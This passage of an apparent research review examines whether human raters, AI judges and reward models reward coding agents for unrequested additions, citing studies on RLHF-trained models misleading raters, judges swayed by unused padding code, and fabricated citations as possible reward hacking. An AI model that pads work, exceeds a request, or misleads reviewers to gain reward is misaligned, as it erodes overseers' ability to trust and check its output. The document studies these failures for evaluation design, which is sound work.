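| The carried-out addition wins only under light review | Raters are responding to an impression that closer checking dispels. Better review would remove much of the reward. |
| The offer wins, and the carried-out addition does no better than none | Raters value the idea but want to make the decision. Their judgments would favour suggestions. |
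| The offer and the carried-out addition do equally well, and both beat no addition | Raters reward initiative but don't care about permission. A reward model would have no reason to favour asking. |
| No addition beats both | Raters penalize initiative of either kind. Agents that overstep probably learned to do so from something else. |
| All three do equally well, with narrow intervals | Raters disregard the addition, so their judgments neither encourage nor discourage it. |
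| A faulty fix with an addition matches or beats a correct plain fix | The addition hides the fault or makes up for it. Training on these judgments could make agents less reliable. |

If raters preferred the carried-out addition under full review, the researchers could then write the same checks in 5 lines and in 40, with identical behaviour. A preference for the 40-line version would suggest that raters reward size.

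The experiment would need dozens of tasks, since validation may be unusually welcome or unwelcome in any one function, and a fairly large number of raters. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference, it would need roughly 200 independent comparisons for each contrast, and more if each person judges several pairs.

The result could also depend on who the raters are. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which code reviewers favoured small, focused changes, but paid raters may not share that preference. The experiment should therefore include both paid raters and developers who maintain the project. It should also ask the developers again after they have built on the code they chose, because their first answer may not reflect the drawbacks of their choice. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used a coding agent recognized that they understood the code less well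 than they would have with a chatbot, but still preferred the agent.

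## How well people can check agent code and long trajectories

A rater can easily see that Output B, the larger fix to the export function, comes with tests and an edited README. But the rater has to read the code closely or run it on the right inputs to discover that its validation rejects dates the export used to accept. Some faults are hard to find even when people look for them. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) gave the example of a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order, and said, "In three minutes, you're never going to find that."

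Suppose Output B has a hidden fault and Output A doesn't. Raters who find the fault choose A, and the rest choose B with probability q. If a share d of the raters find it, then

P(B wins) = q(1 − d)

If q is 0.6, a mild preference for fuller work, B wins 30% of the votes when half the raters find the fault, but 54% when one in ten does. B gets a majority whenever fewer than one rater in six finds the fault. If raters have no preference for fuller work, q is 0.5, and B can't get a majority however badly they check. Poor checking therefore doesn't prove that raters like additions, but it increases the effect of any preference they have.

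### Ten minutes with a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge the outputs of two models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now badly outdated.

Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved an algorithmic problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. In a second task, 35 hired readers had three minutes to check an answer, and the model's argument for it, against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The team paid more for correct verdicts in both tasks.

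The rewards imitated human judgment. In a pilot, raters mostly ran two or three simple tests to check programs, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. For questions, the team used one reward model trained on people's verdicts in the same kind of task and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose:

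| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. Some of the wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read.

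In question answering, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations that readers found convincing. Their reaction is fairly close to rewarding apparent thoroughness. The programming half of the experiment can't show whether raters would reward extra features, because the problems left little room for them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll present the main challenge to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw any of the story. A model trained under those conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

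Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. For programming, they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

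The rise after training is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does to a model. The criticism applies less to the figures from before training. Students who had ten minutes and could run the code still approved about 30% of the wrong programs, even before the model was trained on any imitation of their judgment.

### Running the code before voting

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena where voters can run the programs written by two models, try the apps and edit the code. The site shows both results at the same time so that voters don't favour the faster model. In five months it collected over 14,000 conversations, including 4,731 that had at least two turns, executed code and a vote.

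Two web pages can look equally good as source code even though one is broken, so it helps to run them. The published comparison with and without execution uses AI judges, so it doesn't show how much running the code changed people's votes. GPT-4o matched the human vote 54.6% of the time from the code alone, and 63.8% when it also received execution results such as logs and screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 56.7% to 62.3%. Most of the 15 judges improved, though two did worse by roughly 8 and 10 points. The voters had seen the programs run, so some of the improvement may come from giving the judges the same evidence.

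Running the code reveals some faults but not others. If a rater runs the export function on the user's own file, both outputs produce the right date, and the problem with B's validation appears only if the rater tries other dates. Running an app also shows raters its extra buttons and screens, which could lead them to give more credit for additions, though Zhuo and colleagues didn't test this. People also don't necessarily use the evidence they have. DSArena's users could open the code and files, yet they often chose the report with better figures over one that AI judges considered more correct.

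### Reviewing what an agent did

A trajectory contains evidence missing from a finished patch, but it helps only if someone reads it. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

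For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary of finished tasks and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. These are the results for tasks the agent had got wrong:

| Summary | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

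The tasks differed from one summary to the next, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Zhou and colleagues' simulated users gave failed coding agents credit for much the same reason, but the human participants here went further and took a reasonable-looking process as evidence that the answer was right.

The third study compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one that combined the checklist and the full log. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much with twelve people. Participants who missed an error rated their confidence higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin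 and colleagues based the checklists on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported it had met.

People seem to agree more about whether an agent finished a task than about where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students with screenshots and a list of criteria agreed in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent, about whether it had fully completed the task. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 to 0.88. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained students looked for individual errors in 50 failed runs that averaged 27 steps, and their agreement on a similar scale was 0.54.

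This difference matters for out-of-scope additions because an agent can finish the job and still take one step it shouldn't have. A list of criteria will catch that step only if the list covers what the agent should have left alone. A reviewer also has to keep the request in mind, since a run can look complete without being what the user wanted. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), an AI judge that couldn't see the request passed 98.9% of the runs that fulfilled it and the same share of those that didn't.

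According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person with enough time might have noticed it and acted, but a rater comparing two long runs has twice as much to read.

### Large changes and busy reviewers

Professional reviewers also have more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the project accepts them. By April 2026, about 90% were labeled as AI-written, the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests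 as before.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Yet reviewers did scrutinize AI code. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly reports a negligible difference between agents and people in how often their pull requests introduced bugs. These findings give reason to doubt that thinner review has let through many serious defects. But reversals and bug rates are poor measures of clutter, because developers may leave unneeded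 validation in place for years if it never causes an obvious failure.

Reviewers can spend more time on code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. But their eyes jumped about as far between points as they did on the other code, and these jumps are shorter in detailed reading. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found.

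Large patches are even harder to check when they mix several jobs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. It also cites research showing that unrelated changes in a pull request make defects harder to find. Output B also mixes jobs. A rater who reads its validation, tests and README has less attention left for the line that fixes the date, so the additions could hide a mistake in the work the user asked for.

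A hurried reviewer may instead rely on the agent's description of the change, which is risky. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) notes that earlier research found occasional mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code. If Output B's message mentioned only the date, a rater who trusted it would not consider the validation.

Explanations seem to influence which patch people choose. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two AI-written patches for each of four security flaws. Every patch passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw, preserved the existing functions and looked easy to install. A rater who wanted to preserve existing functions would count B's validation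 against it if they noticed the validation's effect. A clear explanation can help a rater check the code, but it can also reassure one who doesn't check, and this experiment didn't separate the two effects. Some participants switched to the patch they had rejected when Iannone and colleagues falsely told them that a person had written it, so their choices didn't depend only on the code.

### AI help with reviewing

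An AI reviewer can find many faults that people miss. The AI reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, but they wrongly rejected 16% of correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. If 10 programs in 100 were buggy, such a reviewer would flag nearly all 10 along with about 14 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

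The explanations and proposed fixes should help developers tell real warnings from false ones. In an exploratory check by AI judges, the explanation identified the planted bug in nearly every correct rejection, and a developer can run the proposed fix against the tests. Nobody timed developers doing this, so it is unknown whether it saves time overall. A test with planted bugs also can't show whether the reviewer would object to a working feature that nobody had requested.

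In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed often worried that relying on AI made reviews shallower. The study's participants offered useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, such as inaccurate comments, but none for this one.

### What careful reviewers reject

Full review by someone who knows a project's standards gives very different results from a quick check. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two in its *Research Update*. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches in full. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge into the project.

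| Problem | Share of the four passing patches |
|---|---|
| Inadequate tests | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% |
| Incorrect core function | 25% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing patch, while the original tasks had taken developers an average of 1.3 hours. The sample was only four patches, and both projects have unusually high standards. But the most common faults in the patches were omissions of work that the projects expect with every change, so a careful reviewer would have preferred a fuller patch.

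One of METR's examples also includes validation like Output B's. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji. The agent's version begins with three checks that reject arguments of the wrong type, and the human developer's version has none. The tests METR published for this task use only valid arguments, so they couldn't detect the difference.

In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Their decisions were noisy, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so a 34% rate counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly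 half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, for breaking other code or for poor quality. Verbose code and departures from the project's style both counted as poor quality, so the results don't show how often maintainers objected to unrequested work. METR had also told them to ignore missing tests, the most common complaint in the earlier review.

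Maintainers know things that the students in Wen and colleagues' study could not learn in ten minutes, such as which other code depends on a function and what the project expects from every patch. With that knowledge, a maintainer could fault either of the two date fixes, Output A for lacking a test the project requires or Output B for breaking exports that used to work.

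## Tests of AI judges on padded and elaborate work

An AI judge can read a long patch in seconds, so it has less reason than a hurried reviewer to skip over the validation in Output B, the larger fix to the export function. But the amount of code may still affect its verdict. To test this, researchers make counterfactual pairs by adding material that doesn't change what an output does, then compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions.

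### Code that never runs

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) showed six LLM judges a programming problem and one program at a time, and asked whether the program was correct. The judges had no tests or reference solution. The team used 200 beginner contest problems for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a human.

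The team then made six changes that had no effect on how the programs ran. Four of them added comments, and another replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters. The last, which the team calls illusory complexity, inserted a function that the program never used. This table shows how many percentage points each change added to two judges' pass rates, averaged over every language except Go:

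| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment calling the code correct | +6.5 | +11.5 | +8.5 | +10.0 |
| Comment implying an expert author | +1.5 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Random variable names | +0.2 | +5.7 | +3.8 | +7.4 |
| Unused function | −4.5 | −0.8 | +3.2 | +2.3 |
| Comment implying a novice author | −5.5 | −6.0 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
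| Comment misdescribing the task | −24.8 | −16.8 | −15.0 | −9.0 |

The unused function made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient. Across all six judges and five languages, it changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, in no consistent direction. A comment that misdescribed the task changed accuracy by 15.3 points.

Heavier padding had a clearer effect, though Moon and colleagues tested it only with Gemini and Python. Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times their original length. The judge then passed 89% of correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of wrong ones, up from 37%. If a developer used such verdicts as rewards, an agent could get more reward by adding unused functions, and it would gain most when its code was wrong.

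Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent sophistication. They also had the judge write test cases before deciding, which helped only modestly. Adding one unused function still raised the pass rate for wrong programs by 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 under the original prompt, and the judge became less accurate on unmodified code.

### The same code with a "detailed" label

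AI judges can also be less likely to choose an answer when the prompt describes it as long. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and changed only how the prompt described it. Their judges chose between a good and a bad answer on tasks that involved writing code, repairing code or writing tests. In one version, a note described one answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the other as "concise, to-the-point".

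When the correct answer had the "detailed" label, all three judges chose it less often:

| Judge | Writing code, without and with the label | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.5%, 57.6% | 74.4%, 69.2% | 58.4%, 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 61.0%, 30.4% | 67.4%, 51.2% | 62.4%, 25.4% |
| GPT (version not stated) | 80.0%, 70.0% | 82.9%, 77.7% | 77.5%, 61.7% |

The two Qwen models also chose the labelled answer less often when it was wrong, which raised their accuracy. For code writing, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the wrong answer 56% of the time without the label and 28% with it. The label evidently made these judges less likely to choose an answer, whether or not its code was good. The team tested GPT only with the label on the correct answer, so its lower scores could partly reflect confusion caused by the label.

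The effect was often larger on hard problems. GPT's accuracy at judging generated tests fell by 3 points on easy problems and by 20 on hard ones. But for code repair, GPT's largest drop was on medium problems, and the small Qwen coding model lost about as much accuracy on easy problems as on hard ones.

Other labels made the judges more likely to choose an answer. When a note called the correct answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness", GPT chose it 89% of the time in the code-writing task, up from 80%. A note promising step-by-step reasoning also helped, while one promising rich formatting and trivia hurt. The judges apparently favored labels that suggested care over labels that suggested bulk.

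This is compatible with the leniency that Moon and colleagues found, because Zhao and colleagues told the judge that an answer was long, whereas the judge in the earlier experiment had to notice that some functions did nothing. An agent is also unlikely to describe its own patch as "extended". If it calls Output B a more robust version of the fix, the description might affect the judge more like the "refined" label did, although nobody has tested that.

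### Urging a model to try harder

Another experiment measured gains in length and quality separately. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models do four kinds of writing task with two versions of the prompt, one of which ended by stressing the importance of doing well. A panel of three LLM judges, which couldn't see the prompts, compared the results in both orders.

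The panel preferred the work written after the exhortation in 76.8% of comparisons, leaving out ties. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a gap of about 1.2, nearly three times the gap for a 60% preference. Mechanical counts showed how much longer the work had become, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared samples of it on specific qualities. The gains in quality are in standard deviations (SD):

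| Task | Wins after the exhortation | Average extra words | Gains in quality measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 17 | Depth of argument (0.39 SD), coherence and closure (0.29 SD) |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 14 | Average of seven criteria (0.68 SD) |
| Incident reports | 80.7% | 66 | Concrete action items (0.41 SD), specific account of impact (0.37 SD), analysis of detection (0.27 SD) |
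| Chinese-to-English translations | 61.8% | None reported | Fluency (0.31 SD), clear structure (0.28 SD) |

The translations are the best evidence that the judges valued something besides length, because they became more fluent with no reported increase in word count. They may still have become slightly longer, since gains below a quarter of a standard deviation were not reported. The judges' preference was also weakest for translations, which could mean that length accounted for part of the other wins, or just that a translator has less room to improve a text than an essayist does.

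Zhou and Ackerman also compared work written for different promised outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. The promises didn't reliably change the quality of the work and barely changed its length. The panel still tended to prefer the longer version of essays, abstracts and incident reports, with associations between 0.18 and 0.27. Its preferences were also associated with scores for specific qualities of the essays and reports, at 0.21 to 0.33, except for essay coherence at 0.16. The associations with length don't adjust for quality, or vice versa, and because a language model also scored the qualities, those scores may reflect the same preferences as the panel's choices.

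The incident reports are the closest of the four to an agent's work. Such reports normally list follow-up actions, so a more concrete list just makes the report more thorough. The panel's preference for a more concrete list is therefore not evidence that judges would reward an agent for carrying out those actions unasked.

### Do judges like length more than people do?

Judges could have a taste for length and still care about it less than human raters do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared the two directly. Their model treats a judge's underlying score as a rescaled human score plus adjustments for features of the text:

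judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

A positive γ means the judge gives the feature more credit than people do, and a negative γ means it gives less. The sign doesn't show whether the judge rewards or penalizes the feature. For example, suppose β is 1 and people add 1.0 to a response's score for each additional standard deviation of length. A judge with a γ of −0.54 would add 0.46, so it would still prefer longer responses, but about half as strongly as people do.

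The team estimated γ for six judges on two datasets: BigGen Bench, where people scored single responses against detailed criteria, and a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. The coefficient for length was negative for every judge on both datasets, ranging from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 was closest to people on both. LMSYS had found that length strongly predicted Chatbot Arena votes, so a judge could easily give length less weight than those voters did and still favour long answers.

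The coefficients for visible structure had the opposite sign. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave more credit for bold text than people did (coefficients of 0.25 to 0.77). On BigGen Bench, the coefficients for the amount of structure, such as paragraphs and line breaks, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 but were statistically significant for only four judges. Replacing human raters with these judges might therefore lead to shorter answers with more formatting.

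These are associations in existing data, and the researchers didn't alter any responses. They also found no significant differences on technical questions alone, and suggest that judges and people diverge mainly on subjective ones. But their estimates for length were about as large on technical questions as on the full sample, so the smaller sample may be why the technical results weren't significant.

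The results also complicate attempts to correct judges for length. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that if people and judges both value longer answers, removing the judge's preference entirely could move it further from human opinion. That would be a mistake if the aim is to predict what people choose, but reasonable if people overvalue length. The results for text may not hold for files, since DSArena's judges had a somewhat stronger preference than its users for analyses with more generated files.

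### Newer judges and explicit instructions

Recent tests have given conflicting results on whether length bias is still a problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very small effects of length for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The largest verbosity score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the judges scored below 0.005. The paper suggests that judges have become substantially less sensitive to length over two generations of models, but warns against generalizing beyond its one measure and one set of instructions.

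*Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs of responses in which the longer one elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three judges favoured the longer versions, with scores of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. They also preferred a complete response to a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could detect some differences in quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that read images as well as text. Wordier responses with the same meaning swayed them more than the order of presentation did.

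The kind of padding may account for some of the disagreement, because crude repetition is easy to spot but fluent elaboration can look like a better explanation. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges across languages and agent trajectories, includes a verbosity probe that appends repeated sentences to a response. This check is useful, but a judge that passes it could still give an agent credit for twenty different unnecessary steps.

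A judge told to penalize one feature sometimes penalizes a different one. Maia Polo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to lower its scores for responses that contained headers, then compared the new scores with its usual ones. The coefficient for headers went from −0.36 to −1.01, which was well within the margin of error, while the coefficient for lists went from −0.17 to −3.06, though the instruction didn't mention lists. When the team asked it to penalize lists, it did so strongly, and the coefficient for headers barely changed. A judge told to mark down unrequested tests might likewise mark down tests that the project requires.

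### Web apps with features that don't work

Judges of working software face a further problem, because a feature can appear in the code and still fail. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 654 pairs of apps that users had compared in WebDev Arena. Experts checked each app against a list of requirements derived from the request, and their verdicts replaced the users' votes. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the expert verdicts 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people.

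The experts agreed much more often when they had the checklists. In a trial with 100 pairs, two experts working without checklists agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the original voters 53% of the time, counting ties. With checklists written by people, the experts agreed 92% of the time on a set of 50.

A separate test of 502 cases asked whether an app could do a particular thing. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 read the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates apps through the screen, tried the feature. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply these acceptance rates:

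| Judge | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 90% | About 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 94% | About 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the app | 70% | About 19% |

A judge that only reads code could therefore reward an agent for adding features that don't work. If the same rate held for extras, GPT-4.1 would give credit for about two in five broken ones. Using the app catches more faults, but UI-TARS also rejected many working features, often because it failed to operate them. A full evaluation built around UI-TARS agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time.

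The judges could also be too literal. One request called for a row of star ratings labelled "Demonstration", and the app had an equivalent row labelled "Presentation". Human evaluators accepted it, but both kinds of AI judge rejected it, even though they were instructed to accept equivalent features. A judge this literal might also treat a necessary change as out of scope because the user hadn't named it.

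The order in which the apps were presented also affected the verdicts. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose directly between two apps and then swapped their order, it gave inconsistent answers for about 17% of the pairs, nearly always favouring whichever app came second. Telling the model to ignore the order didn't prevent this. An experiment on added features would need to show each pair in both orders, or an effect of order could be mistaken for a preference about content.

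### From inert padding to working additions

Most of these tests use padding that does nothing, so a judge that gives credit for it is plainly mistaken. Output B's validation runs every time someone exports a file, which makes a judge's preference for Output B harder to interpret. The judge may be crediting the validation's real value, failing to notice that the user hadn't asked for it, or both.

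If adding eight functions that never run can make a judge more lenient toward wrong code, its verdict on Output B may depend partly on the size of the patch. Resistance to such padding is only weak evidence that a judge will assess Output B well. A judge can learn to dismiss code that nothing calls or a sentence that repeats an earlier one, and neither rule would catch unrequested validation that works.

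What the judge is asked also matters. Moon and colleagues asked only whether each program was correct. A judge following that instruction should pass Output B if the validation doesn't break anything the task requires, even if the user never wanted it. The judge could be perfectly accurate and still give an agent no reason to stay within the request.

The six outputs proposed earlier for human raters could also be used to test AI judges, at far lower cost. It would help to add a seventh version that fixes the date and includes the validation code but never calls it. A judge that preferred this version to the plain fix would be rewarding bulk. If it preferred only the version in which the validation runs, researchers could repeat the comparison and ask explicitly what the user had authorized. A judge that then switched to the plain fix would have been able to recognize the addition as out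 of scope even before it was asked.

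## Reward models: scores for added content and their effect in training

Developers can instruct an AI judge to check what the user authorized, but they can't instruct a conventional reward model, which can only apply what it learned from the preferred outputs in its training data. If those outputs tended to contain more than the rejected ones, the reward model may score added content higher, and training will then push the agent toward adding it.

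### Answers rewritten to contain more

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour an answer that has more of one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites so that both would have the side effects of rewriting. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

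The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Lists added little to this disagreement, because people liked them about as much as the reward models did. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs. Of the five features, vagueness is the closest to superficial coverage, where an answer touches on many things without dealing properly with any of them.

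All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. Human annotators had chosen the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had jargon.

The 89.5% figure counts how often the models scored the list higher, not by how much, so it doesn't show that they exaggerated the 65.5% preference. A 65.5% preference is a gap of about 0.64 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a reward model that learned exactly this bonus for lists would favour the list in every pair that was otherwise equal. The correlations are better evidence of a mismatch. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature was correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

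The team then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. This lowered the average rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, though for length it fell by only 3.4 points. For lists, conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had already matched people's preference and the new training pushed them past it.

### Newer models that mark down length

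Some recent reward models seem to have overcorrected for length in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, where a solution can be made much longer without affecting whether it is correct. For each problem, they had a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the ordinary correct ones.

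Each reward model chose between a correct solution and a wrong one, once with the ordinary correct solution and once with a padded version of it. A model with no length bias would choose correctly as often in both cases. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the ordinary solutions but often chose correctly when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padding, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Three of the five models came from one family with the same training method, so the newer results are not fully independent.

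Fein and colleagues did not compare the short correct solutions directly with the padded correct ones. That comparison would have been closer to comparing Output A, the one-line fix to the export function, with Output B, the same fix plus validation, tests and documentation. A reward model that gives longer outputs lower scores would probably favour A, but it could also favour a short faulty patch over a correct one that has to change several files.

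Developers can therefore no longer safely assume that a reward model favours longer work. They have to test their own reward model on the kind of work their agent does, since neither of these experiments included code.

### Citations as a sign of completeness

Added content can also make an answer look well researched. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a simple preference model whose only inputs were the number of citations in an answer, whether their format looked right, and whether the author and journal names looked plausible. The model had no information about whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi fitted it to answers from one family of language models. Half of the answers came from models that had been through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

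On a different family, this preference model favoured the post-trained model's answer over the raw model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference was almost entirely for more citations, not more convincing ones. A reward model that counted tests or files without checking them could favour Output B for the same reason.

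When a prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of the post-trained models' answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the share only to 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

But Naboulsi's preference model is a stand-in, and nobody used it to train a model. Most of the rise in fabrication during post-training had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause the fabrication but that this is unproven, since the models may simply be following an instruction to cite sources they don't know.

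### How training magnifies a small preference

Tests on fixed outputs show which one a reward model scores higher, but the effect on an agent also depends on how strongly training optimizes for the score. Developers often limit this optimization by penalizing the trained model for differing from the starting model. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities depart from the original ones. A setting called β controls how strong the penalty is.

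Suppose the agent can produce only Output A or Output B. It starts with probability q of producing B and has probability p after training. Training tries to maximize the average score minus the penalty:

p·rB + (1 − p)·rA − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best value of p:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (rB − rA)/β

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the best policy produces each output with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. For two outputs A and B, training therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by exp((rB − rA)/β).

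If 60% of raters prefer B, the score gap is ln 1.5. With β = 0.1, the odds of B rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table shows how this depends on β and on how often the agent produced B before training:

| β | Odds of B multiplied by | Final share of B, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 11% | 2% |
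| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 75% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99% | 97% |

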